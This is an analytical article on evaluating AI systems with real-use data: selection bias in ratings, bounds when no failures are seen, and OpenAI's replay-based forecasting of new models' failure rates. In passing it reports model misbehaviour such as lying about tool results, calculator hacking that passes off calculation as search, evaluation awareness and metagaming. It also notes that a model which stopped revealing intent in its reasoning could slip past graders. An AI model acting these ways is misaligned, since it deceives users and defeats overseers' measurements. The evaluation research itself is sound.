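# Evaluating AI systems with data from real use

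## Deployment data and what a sample of it can show

Deployment data, also called production data, are records of what an AI system received and did in real use. A chatbot's records hold users' messages and the system's replies, and often ratings, refusals and calls to outside tools such as a search engine. A driverless car's records hold miles driven and crashes. Companies collect most of these data for debugging, compliance or incident investigation, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Developers, regulators and researchers now also use them to judge how well a system behaves. Whether the records suit this different purpose depends on which cases they include and what someone wants to conclude.

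Before a release, developers test a model on prompts written by people or other models, or on real prompts picked for their difficulty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives three reasons why results on such prompts may reveal little about ordinary use. A test suite may be too narrow to cover the uses that set off a failure. Its prompts are deliberately unrepresentative, since its makers often chose them to provoke failures. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), adds that someone must build a new test set for each newly imagined harm.

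Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, that a model may answer the same input differently on different occasions, and that controlled tests leave out the variety of real interactions. Real conversations contain that variety, including uses that no test designer thought of, but they have no answer key and may not cover the cases an evaluator cares about.

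### What a failure rate averages over

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs, so it changes with the mix even if the system stays the same. To be meaningful, the rate has to come with a statement of which inputs it covers and what counts as one case. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. One sample weighted users in proportion to how much they wrote, while the other took at most six messages from each user. If a fault repeatedly affected a few heavy users, it would correctly be counted as common in the first sample and rare in the second.

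People also confuse denominators when they compare products. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude figure excluding conversations unrelated to an occupation.

The target population is the set of uses someone wants to draw a conclusion about. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, distinguishes it from everything that shaped the record of a deployed chatbot, such as safety filters, product logging and users' choices. Lin and colleagues go further and treat the conditions of deployment as part of the claim, so they consider a failure rate incomplete if it is reported without them.

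Evaluators use deployment data to try to answer three questions: how often the system failed on the recorded traffic, how often it will fail on future traffic, and how it would behave on inputs that are rare in that traffic. Counting failures answers the first question if the record is complete and the failures are labelled correctly.

A forecast needs more than a sample of past use, because use changes. Distribution shift is a change in the mix of inputs between the data studied and the situation a conclusion is about. On ChatGPT's consumer plans, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, while daily volume grew almost sixfold. Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the change in share to existing users who altered their habits, so an evaluator who followed a fixed group of users would have seen it too. New features also change the mix. Messages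 about images and other media spiked in April 2025, when OpenAI released a new image generator. Williams and colleagues list other causes, including world events, third-party tools, the seasons, and changes in privacy rules, which alter the data available for study. They advise readers to treat the forecasts in their paper as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

A log without failures gives an evaluator almost no information about how a system handles inputs that its traffic rarely contains. A chatbot's logs may include millions of requests for help with an essay and none from a user who has connected it to a laboratory instrument that went on sale last week. Prompts written to test such cases give more information. Williams and colleagues argue for using real traffic in other cases, but they still call traditional tests crucial for rare and severe risks.

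### Where cases drop out

Cases are lost at five stages before an analyst counts them: use, logging, privacy exclusions, sampling and labelling. The loss alone does limited harm, but it causes selection bias when a case's chance of being kept is related to what the analyst wants to measure.

Deployment data covers only the people who use a system. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) checked the languages of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with language models. English accounted for 76.3% of them, though the International Telecommunication Union estimates that only 25.9% of internet users speak English. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations and 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. A model could fail badly in Hindi and still do very well on this collection. User populations also change over time. Among ChatGPT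 users whose first names suggested a gender, about 80% of early active users had typically masculine names, compared with 48% by June 2025.

The operator decides which events to log, how to define them and what to do about gaps. Lin and colleagues warn that differences in these choices can look like differences in performance. Some gaps are unintended side effects of engineering. ChatGPT opened to people without an account in April 2024, but Chatterji and colleagues had access to their messages only from March 2025, so they excluded these users entirely. Logs rarely record what people do with an answer after they close the window. In policing and some other settings, the system's outputs influence which cases enter the record, which creates a feedback loop.

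Privacy settings and product boundaries exclude much more. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business and education plans, users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that were banned or deactivated. These exclusions may matter little for a study of what people use a chatbot for, but they could matter a great deal for a study of harm, since banned accounts are an obvious place to look for misuse and minors' conversations are among those an evaluator would most want to see. Williams and colleagues used conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. They left out temporary chats, employee traffic, the enterprise product, the programming interface that other companies build on, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. They say their estimates best represent this filtered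 set of conversations.

Analysts control how they sample, but a sensible-looking rule can still bias the sample. Chatterji and colleagues were able to correct for uneven sampling. They drew from a table that was itself a sample, at a rate that had varied over time, but they knew the total number of messages and could weight the sample back to it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google and included only developers who had made more than ten requests in about nine weeks. The rule was meant to screen out people who were merely typing greetings, but it would also have removed anyone who tried the assistant, disliked it and soon gave up.

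The last step is labelling. Users label a few replies by clicking a thumb up or down. A grader, which is a language model instructed to label whether a reply shows a given behaviour, can label the entire sample. This removes the bias from users choosing which replies to rate, but it adds the grader's mistakes, and a grader given fixed categories puts every case into one of them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the OpenAI study, examined 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. When software grouped the conversations by topic without a preset list, it revealed uses such as religion, health and online earning, which a fixed scheme had placed under generic headings.

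### How a small correlation makes a large error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much damage selection does to an average. For any set of records, however it came about, the average in the record differs from the average in the whole population by

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of cases that the record includes. The standard deviation σ measures how much the outcome varies from case to case, and ρ is the correlation between whether a case is in the record and its outcome.

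The identity follows from algebra. If each case is marked 1 when it enters the record and 0 when it does not, the error equals the covariance between that mark and the outcome, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the mark's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula's square root, √((1 − f)/f). The only condition is that the recorded values are correct, because a mislabelled case adds a separate error.

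Suppose that 90% of a million conversations satisfy the user, and that satisfied users leave a rating 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 3% of the time. There will be 9,000 favourable ratings and 3,000 unfavourable ones, which puts satisfaction at 75%. In Meng's terms, f is 0.012, so √((1 − f)/f) is about 9.07. The standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, and ρ is about −0.055. The product of the three is about −0.15, so the ratings understate satisfaction by 15 percentage points. The square root multiplies the correlation by about nine, which is why a correlation that most people would dismiss as negligible produces an error this large.

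With a miss of fifteen points, the 12,000 ratings are no more accurate than about 4 ratings drawn at random. A random sample of n conversations typically misses by σ/√n, and 0.3/√n equals 0.15 when n is 4. The usual margin-of-error formula leaves out ρ and gives 75% plus or minus 0.8 points. Ten times as much traffic would shrink that margin to a quarter of a point but leave the estimate at 75%. Meng's summary is "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Getting everyone to rate ten times as often would not help either, because the error depends only on the ratio between the two response rates, and at 10% and 30% the estimate is still 75%.

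Meng used the example of the 2016 US presidential election, estimating from a large online survey a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, give an estimate of the vote share no better than one from a random sample of about 400.

No analysis of the ratings alone can reveal ρ, because everybody in the sample left a rating, so whether a user rates does not vary within it. The same counts of 9,000 and 3,000 would appear if only half of all users were satisfied and rated 1.8% of the time, while dissatisfied users rated 0.6% of the time. Choosing between these explanations requires outside information, but a small amount can be enough. If an operator picked 400 conversations at random and got an answer from every user, it would know satisfaction to within about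 three points.

Real ratings can be sparser than in the example. At Google, Nam and colleagues found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. They then looked for signs of satisfaction in the wording of the developer's next message, which gave a signal in about 8% of turns, though people still chose when to show a feeling. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive, perhaps because users have to write a correction to get a better answer but can move on without comment when they are happy. Chatterji and colleagues also classified users' next messages on ChatGPT and found that good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025. The two studies covered different products and users and used different classifiers, and neither ratio is a satisfaction rate.

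### Reweighting and its limits

Reweighting can correct for some selection if the analyst knows how the mix of uses in the data differs from the mix in the target population. Suppose 80% of a system's conversations are about coding, where it fails 0.1% of the time, and 20% are about personal advice, where it fails 0.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 0.18%. If the target population is an even mix of the two, the rate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 0.5%, or 0.30%. To get this rate from the data, the analyst weights each conversation by its category's share of the target population divided by that category's share of the data, which is 0.625 for coding and 2.5 for advice.

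The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each use stays the same. If people seek advice on more serious matters next year, 0.5% will be the wrong failure rate to weight. Weighting also reduces precision, and Meng gives a version of the identity with an extra factor that grows with the spread of the weights. Reweighting 10,000 conversations from the 80/20 mix to an even one leaves them with roughly the information of 6,400. If a use made up 0.1% of the record but 20% of the target, its ten conversations would each have a weight of 200, and the full 10,000 would provide only about as much information as 250.

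Weighting cannot correct for a use that is absent from the data, because there are no cases to weight. Suppose a tenth of future traffic will be medical questions and the record has none. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.18% plus a tenth of the unknown failure rate on medical questions, so it could be anywhere from 0.16% to 10.16%. To narrow that range, an analyst needs data from another source or an argument that medical questions resemble a use already in the record.

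Reweighting by topic also fails when the selection happens inside each topic. In the ratings example, if 90% of users are satisfied in every topic but dissatisfied users are three times as likely as satisfied ones to rate, the ratings show 75% satisfaction in every topic and in any weighted average of them. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) ran into this problem in an experiment at Cisco, reported in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Their method sorts conversations into topics, estimates satisfaction in each and weights the results by each topic's true share of traffic. They tested it on a public dataset, using scores from the model GPT-4 as a stand-in for the truth and simulating users who rated selectively. Without outside information, every version of the method missed by 22 to 33 points. Each topic supplies only two counts, thumbs up and thumbs down, but the analyst must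 find three unknowns: the satisfaction rate and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users.

A version that started from rough assumptions about response rates was off by 4 to 13 points, while the raw average was off by 25 to 43. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can get the information it needs for those assumptions from its own feedback channel, which seems too optimistic. The ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up depends on both users' satisfaction and their willingness to rate, and willingness to rate is the unknown here. Also, in a simulation the researchers set the response rates themselves. They cite a live deployment where raw ratings gave 34% and the corrected figure was 83%, but their source is their own earlier disclosure.

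Comparisons between models run into the same problem. Suppose two models match each other's failure rate on coding and on advice, but one has the 80/20 traffic and the other has the even mix. Their logs show overall failure rates of 0.18% and 0.30%, so the second looks much worse only because its users bring a different mix of topics. Weighting the results by topic would fix that. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) deals with a harder case, in which users choose their model and some unrecorded trait affects both their choice and their verdict. An expert, for example, might prefer one model and also be harder to please. An A/B test removes the link between the trait and the model by assigning users to versions at random, but such tests are expensive and disruptive, so they tend to be small.

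### When a sample contains no failures

The true failure rate may be above zero even if an analyst finds no failures in n conversations. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p and ln(0.05) ≈ −3, the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 conversations with no failures, the bound is about 0.03%.

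OpenAI says its method of replaying past conversations with a new model cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 600,000 cases without a failure to rule out a rate that high. Such rates matter for a large chatbot. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so a failure in one of every 200,000 would have happened 90,000 times a week.

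The rule holds only for independent cases drawn at random from the target population, and deployment data often don't meet these conditions. The 202,590 conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) came from 1,252 volunteers, an average of about 160 each. If a failure depends mainly on the person writing, for example on their language or health, the number of independent cases is closer to 1,252. Finding no failures would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.24%, whereas treating every conversation as independent would put it at 0.0015%. A grader that catches only half of all failures doubles the bound, from 3/n to 6/n.

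The bound also applies only to the mix of uses that was sampled. Suppose a random sample of a million conversations contains no failures, so the overall failure rate is at most about three in a million. If one in a thousand of those conversations concerned medicine for a child, the sample includes only 1,000 such conversations, and the failure rate for that use could still be three in a thousand.

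## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new model's failures

Deployment data describe the model that produced them, but a developer about to release a new model needs to know how often the new one will fail. In OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cut each off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They use the share of new replies that contain a given failure as their forecast of its rate after release.

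### From an old conversation to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations. For each one they keep the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and remove the rest.
2. They run the new model on each prefix to get a fresh reply, a step known as resampling.
3. They run an automated audit over the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on their list.
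4. They add what the audit finds to the list, fix the wording of a grader's instructions for each kind, and record how often each grader flags a reply. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic from the new model. They check whether the audit missed a kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast came.

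Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The team forecast rates for 20 categories of GPT-5.4's behavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine covered evaluation awareness and forms of misalignment, such as telling a user that work is continuing in the background when it isn't. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last reply in each conversation. The team sampled by message, so people who send more messages count for more, and all rates are per reply.

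OpenAI excluded some conversations, including temporary chats and those with attachments, from both the data behind its forecasts and the traffic it used to check them. An accurate forecast is therefore evidence only about the filtered traffic. If people misuse the model more often in temporary chats, for example, the check would not reveal it.

### Rises and falls

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict which failures would become more or less common. They compared it with a test that OpenAI already reports in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model. The test uses prompts from real traffic that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult and warns that its error rates do not represent average traffic.

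The simulation and the hard prompts have nine categories of disallowed content in common. Across the three updates from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and then GPT-5.4, there were 27 changes in these categories' real failure rates, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the hard prompts were right about 7 (54%).

The researchers chose the 13 cases by how much the real rate had changed, which nobody knows before a release. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. On the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts were right slightly more often, 9 times against 8. A developer would probably rather know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. Going by the published rates, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got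 the direction right in 10 of them. That is still a good record, though in one of those 10 it forecast that self-harm failures would fall more than fivefold, and they fell by about a tenth.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any of the extremism prompts, so each comparison was a tie, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10. The ties show a weakness of fixed tests, because a failure rate of zero cannot fall and may stay at zero while the rate in real use rises.

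When Williams and colleagues announced the paper, they presented the 92% as a result of their GPT-5.4 study, but only 4 of the 13 changes are from that study. The simulation got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right. The other nine changes come from retrospective studies of earlier releases, so their outcomes already existed when the team ran the simulation.

### A close forecast and a bad miss

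Predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a rate. For GPT-5.4 the team also published a predicted rate for each category, and these predictions ranged from nearly exact to useless. The errors below are multiplicative, meaning the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller.

| Failure (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
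|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

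Lying about tools means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207, so it correctly predicted that this failure would roughly triple. The team settled on this forecast before looking at the real rates but after GPT-5.4 was released, so it could not inform the decision to release the model.

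In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced it, in an earlier post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate was 35.2. Sampling noise cannot explain the gap, because the forecast corresponds to about three flagged replies in 200,000 and the real rate to about 70. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

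Across all forecasts, the median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. For GPT-5.4, simply copying GPT-5.2's rates does about as well as the simulation, with a correlation of about 0.87 compared with 0.88 and a median error of about 1.5 for both. Some failures are a hundred times more common than others in every model, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome.

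### What the preregistered tests found

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4, meaning they recorded their predictions and the tests for judging them before seeing the results. They predicted that the simulation would beat an assumption of no change from GPT-5.2, that it would beat estimates based on the hard prompts, and that no new kind of misalignment would occur above a stated rate.

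They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If p is the forecast share of failing replies and q the real share, the score is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. For lying about tools, q is 0.002068. The simulation's forecast of 0.00198 scores 0.01485 and the no-change forecast of 0.00065 scores 0.01583, so the simulation is ahead by 0.00097. On calculator hacking it is behind by 0.00057. It loses more, 0.00100, on fabricated facts, even though that forecast was off by only 2.5 times. The score counts every reply, so a moderate miss on a common failure can cost more than a huge miss on a rare one.

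These three categories determine the result of the comparison with the no-change forecast, because the differences in the other seventeen almost cancel out. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers used a sign-flip test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so they tried every combination of signs and counted how many gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one. The share was 66% (p = 0.66), which gives no support to the hypothesis that the simulation was better.

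The simulation predicted failure rates better than the hard prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The comparison is fragile because the team converted hard-prompt scores into rates by drawing a line for each category through only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 11.4. That category and sexual content account for three quarters of the simulation's lead.

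The p-values also depend on which version of the forecasts one uses. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had seen the outcomes. The team began looking at the outcomes on 21 April and later found two mistakes. A programming error had made the hard-prompt estimates too weak, and someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it should have. Williams and colleagues list the results at each stage.

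| Stage | Better than no change | p | Better than hard prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, with outcomes known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The copying error alone explains why the comparison with the no-change forecast shifted between April and the final version. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 should not be described as confirmatory, because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March row deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because it contains the only forecasts OpenAI could have used when it decided on the release. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either alternative.

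Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Some of this difference follows from how they split the categories. A no-change forecast's error is the size of the change, so sorting by size puts that forecast's worst results in one group and its best in the other. But developers do care most about large changes, and a no-change forecast can never predict one.

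The third hypothesis concerned kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. The threshold was 0.00286%, about one reply in 35,000. In 700,000 conversations, something that common would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic. This shows that no new misbehaviour was that common only if the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times, and the evidence for that is thin. In a retrospective run, the audit found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, which is encouraging because the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5, before the behaviour existed. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it is the only example.

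### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people write different things to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra run. They write 5.4 → 5.2 for GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, which is the forecast. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they could also run 5.4 → 5.4, in which the model replies to prefixes from its own traffic. The total error then splits into two factors:

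real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate in 5.4 → 5.4) × (rate in 5.4 → 5.4 ÷ rate in 5.4 → 5.2)

The left-hand factor compares real and simulated replies by the same model on the same traffic, so any gap beyond sampling noise comes from the test environment. In the right-hand factor, the environment stays fixed and only the prefixes change. The two factors can also have opposite effects and partly cancel.

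The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore accounts for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software ChatGPT uses, and they say they have since fixed this.

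This result is more encouraging than the opposite would have been, because engineers can fix a test environment but can't make users behave as they did before. The diagnosis required GPT-5.4's real traffic, so it came too late to help with that model. Before a release, a developer can only replay the current model on its own conversations, measure the simulation's error, and hope that it will be off by the same factor for the next model.

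That adjustment would have worked for harassment. The simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0, about 1.5 times higher. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same factor raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. The same adjustment makes the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse. It clearly helps in four of the nine disallowed-content categories with published figures.

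Traffic also changes while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that the failure rate for the typical category varied more from week to week within a release than between one model and the next. For the categories with the most variation, the change of model mattered more. OpenAI adjusts the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and makes other changes while a model is in use, so the weekly variation does not come from users alone. Some of it must also be sampling noise, because if 200,000 conversations are spread over seven weeks, a failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies will turn up only once or twice a week. Even so, GPT-5.2's failure rate is an average of a rate that changes over time, and it depends on which weeks are chosen.

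The GPT-5.4 forecasts used prefixes from 11 December to 31 January to predict traffic from 12 to 26 March. The team chose a long window to smooth out seasonal effects, but now thinks the most recent traffic might have worked better.

### Whether the model can tell

Evaluators can already conclude less from standard tests because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. According to the news site Transformer, the evaluation organisation Apollo said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised evaluations so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

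Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would recognise replayed conversations as evaluations. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to label each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations and, by OpenAI's figures, 5.1% of simulated ones. For standard tests, including coding benchmarks, mathematics problems and alignment tests, the share was between 98.9% and 100%. GPT-5.2 could usually recognise these tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

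The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In 0.018% of real conversations, the model reasoned explicitly that someone was evaluating its alignment, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. Metagaming, which is reasoning about how a reply will be graded, rewarded or monitored, occurred in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% in the test groups. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

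The advantage over standard tests is too large for any plausible measurement flaw to explain away. The close match with real traffic is less certain, because GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations in this experiment. A new model would continue conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect the difference.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute studied a similar question. They had six models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Differences between the models that had written the real conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, and every judge found conversations by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. The researchers then removed up to nine messages from the end of the conversations and had the judging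 model write new ones. At every cutoff they tested, the original model still accounted for between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation. So replacing the last reply does not turn an old conversation into one that the new model might have had.

The result matters most for anyone who replays one company's conversations with another company's model. OpenAI's forecasts used models from a single family, whose styles are presumably closer. The study measured how natural the conversations looked to the judges, but did not test whether models behaved better or worse as a result.

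Under Williams and colleagues' post announcing their paper, a reader asked what makes a model suspect that simulated traffic is a test. According to the reply, tool errors and other surprises can do so, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. The person replying added that without simulated tools, models were less suspicious in simulation than in real use, probably because fewer things go wrong in simulation. If so, the forecasts would also be flawed, since Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

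### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat is simpler than replaying the work of a coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and sends requests over many steps. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. An unreleased model allowed to act on the live systems could leak data or delete files, which are the kinds of failure the test is meant to detect.

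Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees, all from a subset for which they had the full state of the code. GPT-5.4 had carried out the original tasks, GPT-5.5 was the new agent, and GPT-5.4 also made up the tool results. To make those results realistic, the researchers gave the simulator four aids:

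- the original transcript, so that an identical call gets an identical result and past failures recur
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated version of the last stretch of a task and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

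That figure is specific to a judge of the same generation as the simulator, after the researchers had spent eight rounds improving both sets of instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the method with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, in which the simulated version won only 42% of the time. The two tests also used different agents, so a sharper judge may not be the only reason for the difference. Even results that look right to a judge could lead an agent to act differently. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, where the misalignment rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

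The original transcript is less useful when the new agent acts differently from the old one. This is a problem because developers most need to test the models that behave differently. If the new agent runs a command that the old one never tried, on a service that the simulator can only read, the simulator's output is only a guess at what would have happened.

### How representative a replay is

The sample represents the previous model's filtered traffic during the sampled weeks. Williams and colleagues call it representative of the contexts in which the new model will operate, but that depends on how much the new model changes the conversations.

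Each simulation covers a single reply. In real use, a reply affects what the user writes next, so after ten exchanges with a more flattering model, a conversation may have gone in a direction it would never have taken with the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company tests mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users, because some problems may emerge only there. Encouragement of emotional reliance was among the worst misses in the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with a forecast rate of 10.6 and a real rate of 32.1. This is consistent with single-reply simulations missing problems that develop over a conversation, although the test environment may also have contributed.

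There is fairly good evidence that, for this one release, the new model's influence on conversations had a real but moderate effect on the measured rates. The prefixes in the 5.4 → 5.4 run come from real conversations with GPT-5.4, so they already reflect how the model changed the earlier exchanges and how users adapted to it. Using them instead of GPT-5.2's prefixes changed no rate by more than about 2.5 times. Simulating several turns also brought no meaningful improvement in the team's preliminary experiments.

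However, GPT-5.4 was a modest step from GPT-5.2 in the same product, and the measurement covered only the second and third weeks after release. People may need longer to discover what a new model can do and start giving it bigger tasks. Williams and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence about a release that gives the model substantially new abilities to act, such as new tools, because the old prefixes would contain no requests that use them. The sample also doesn't help much with very rare failures. For those, the researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. The forecasts were less accurate when they replayed WildChat, a public collection of older chats, instead of recent traffic.

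A separate problem is that the forecast and the measured rate both depend on the same graders. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools in both the simulation and real traffic, the forecast can look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate. Likewise, if a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 5, it will report twice the true rate both before and after the release. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false positives from its grader for fabricated facts.

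For the misalignment categories, the graders also read the model's private reasoning. For example, fabricating a fact counts only if the reasoning indicates that the model knows the claim is untrue. If a model stopped writing such things down, its forecast failure rate and its measured rate after release would both fall and would still agree, even though its answers had not changed.

### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

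Outside researchers cannot repeat the validation because it needs OpenAI's private traffic, and OpenAI's own record since GPT-5.4 is incomplete. In April 2026, the company published simulated rates for GPT-5.5 but said that the pipeline was experimental and its biases were sometimes significant. In July, it reported that it had changed the pipeline too much since then to check those forecasts fairly, so the method's fifth step was missing for the first release after the study.

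Such changes make the published forecasts hard to compare. The GPT-5.5 card gives a forecast of 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, and the GPT-5.6 card gives 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more than 80% lower. Most of that drop probably comes from the measurement, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the same simulation.

Comparing two simulations in this way improves on the original design because any error that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI also began to publish the simulation's error when it replays the current model on that model's own traffic. The median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, and several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise. In the comparison, disallowed sexual content rose 40% and bad replies about mental health fell roughly 40%. OpenAI used a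 lenient threshold, p below 0.1, and did not correct for testing many categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed by chance.

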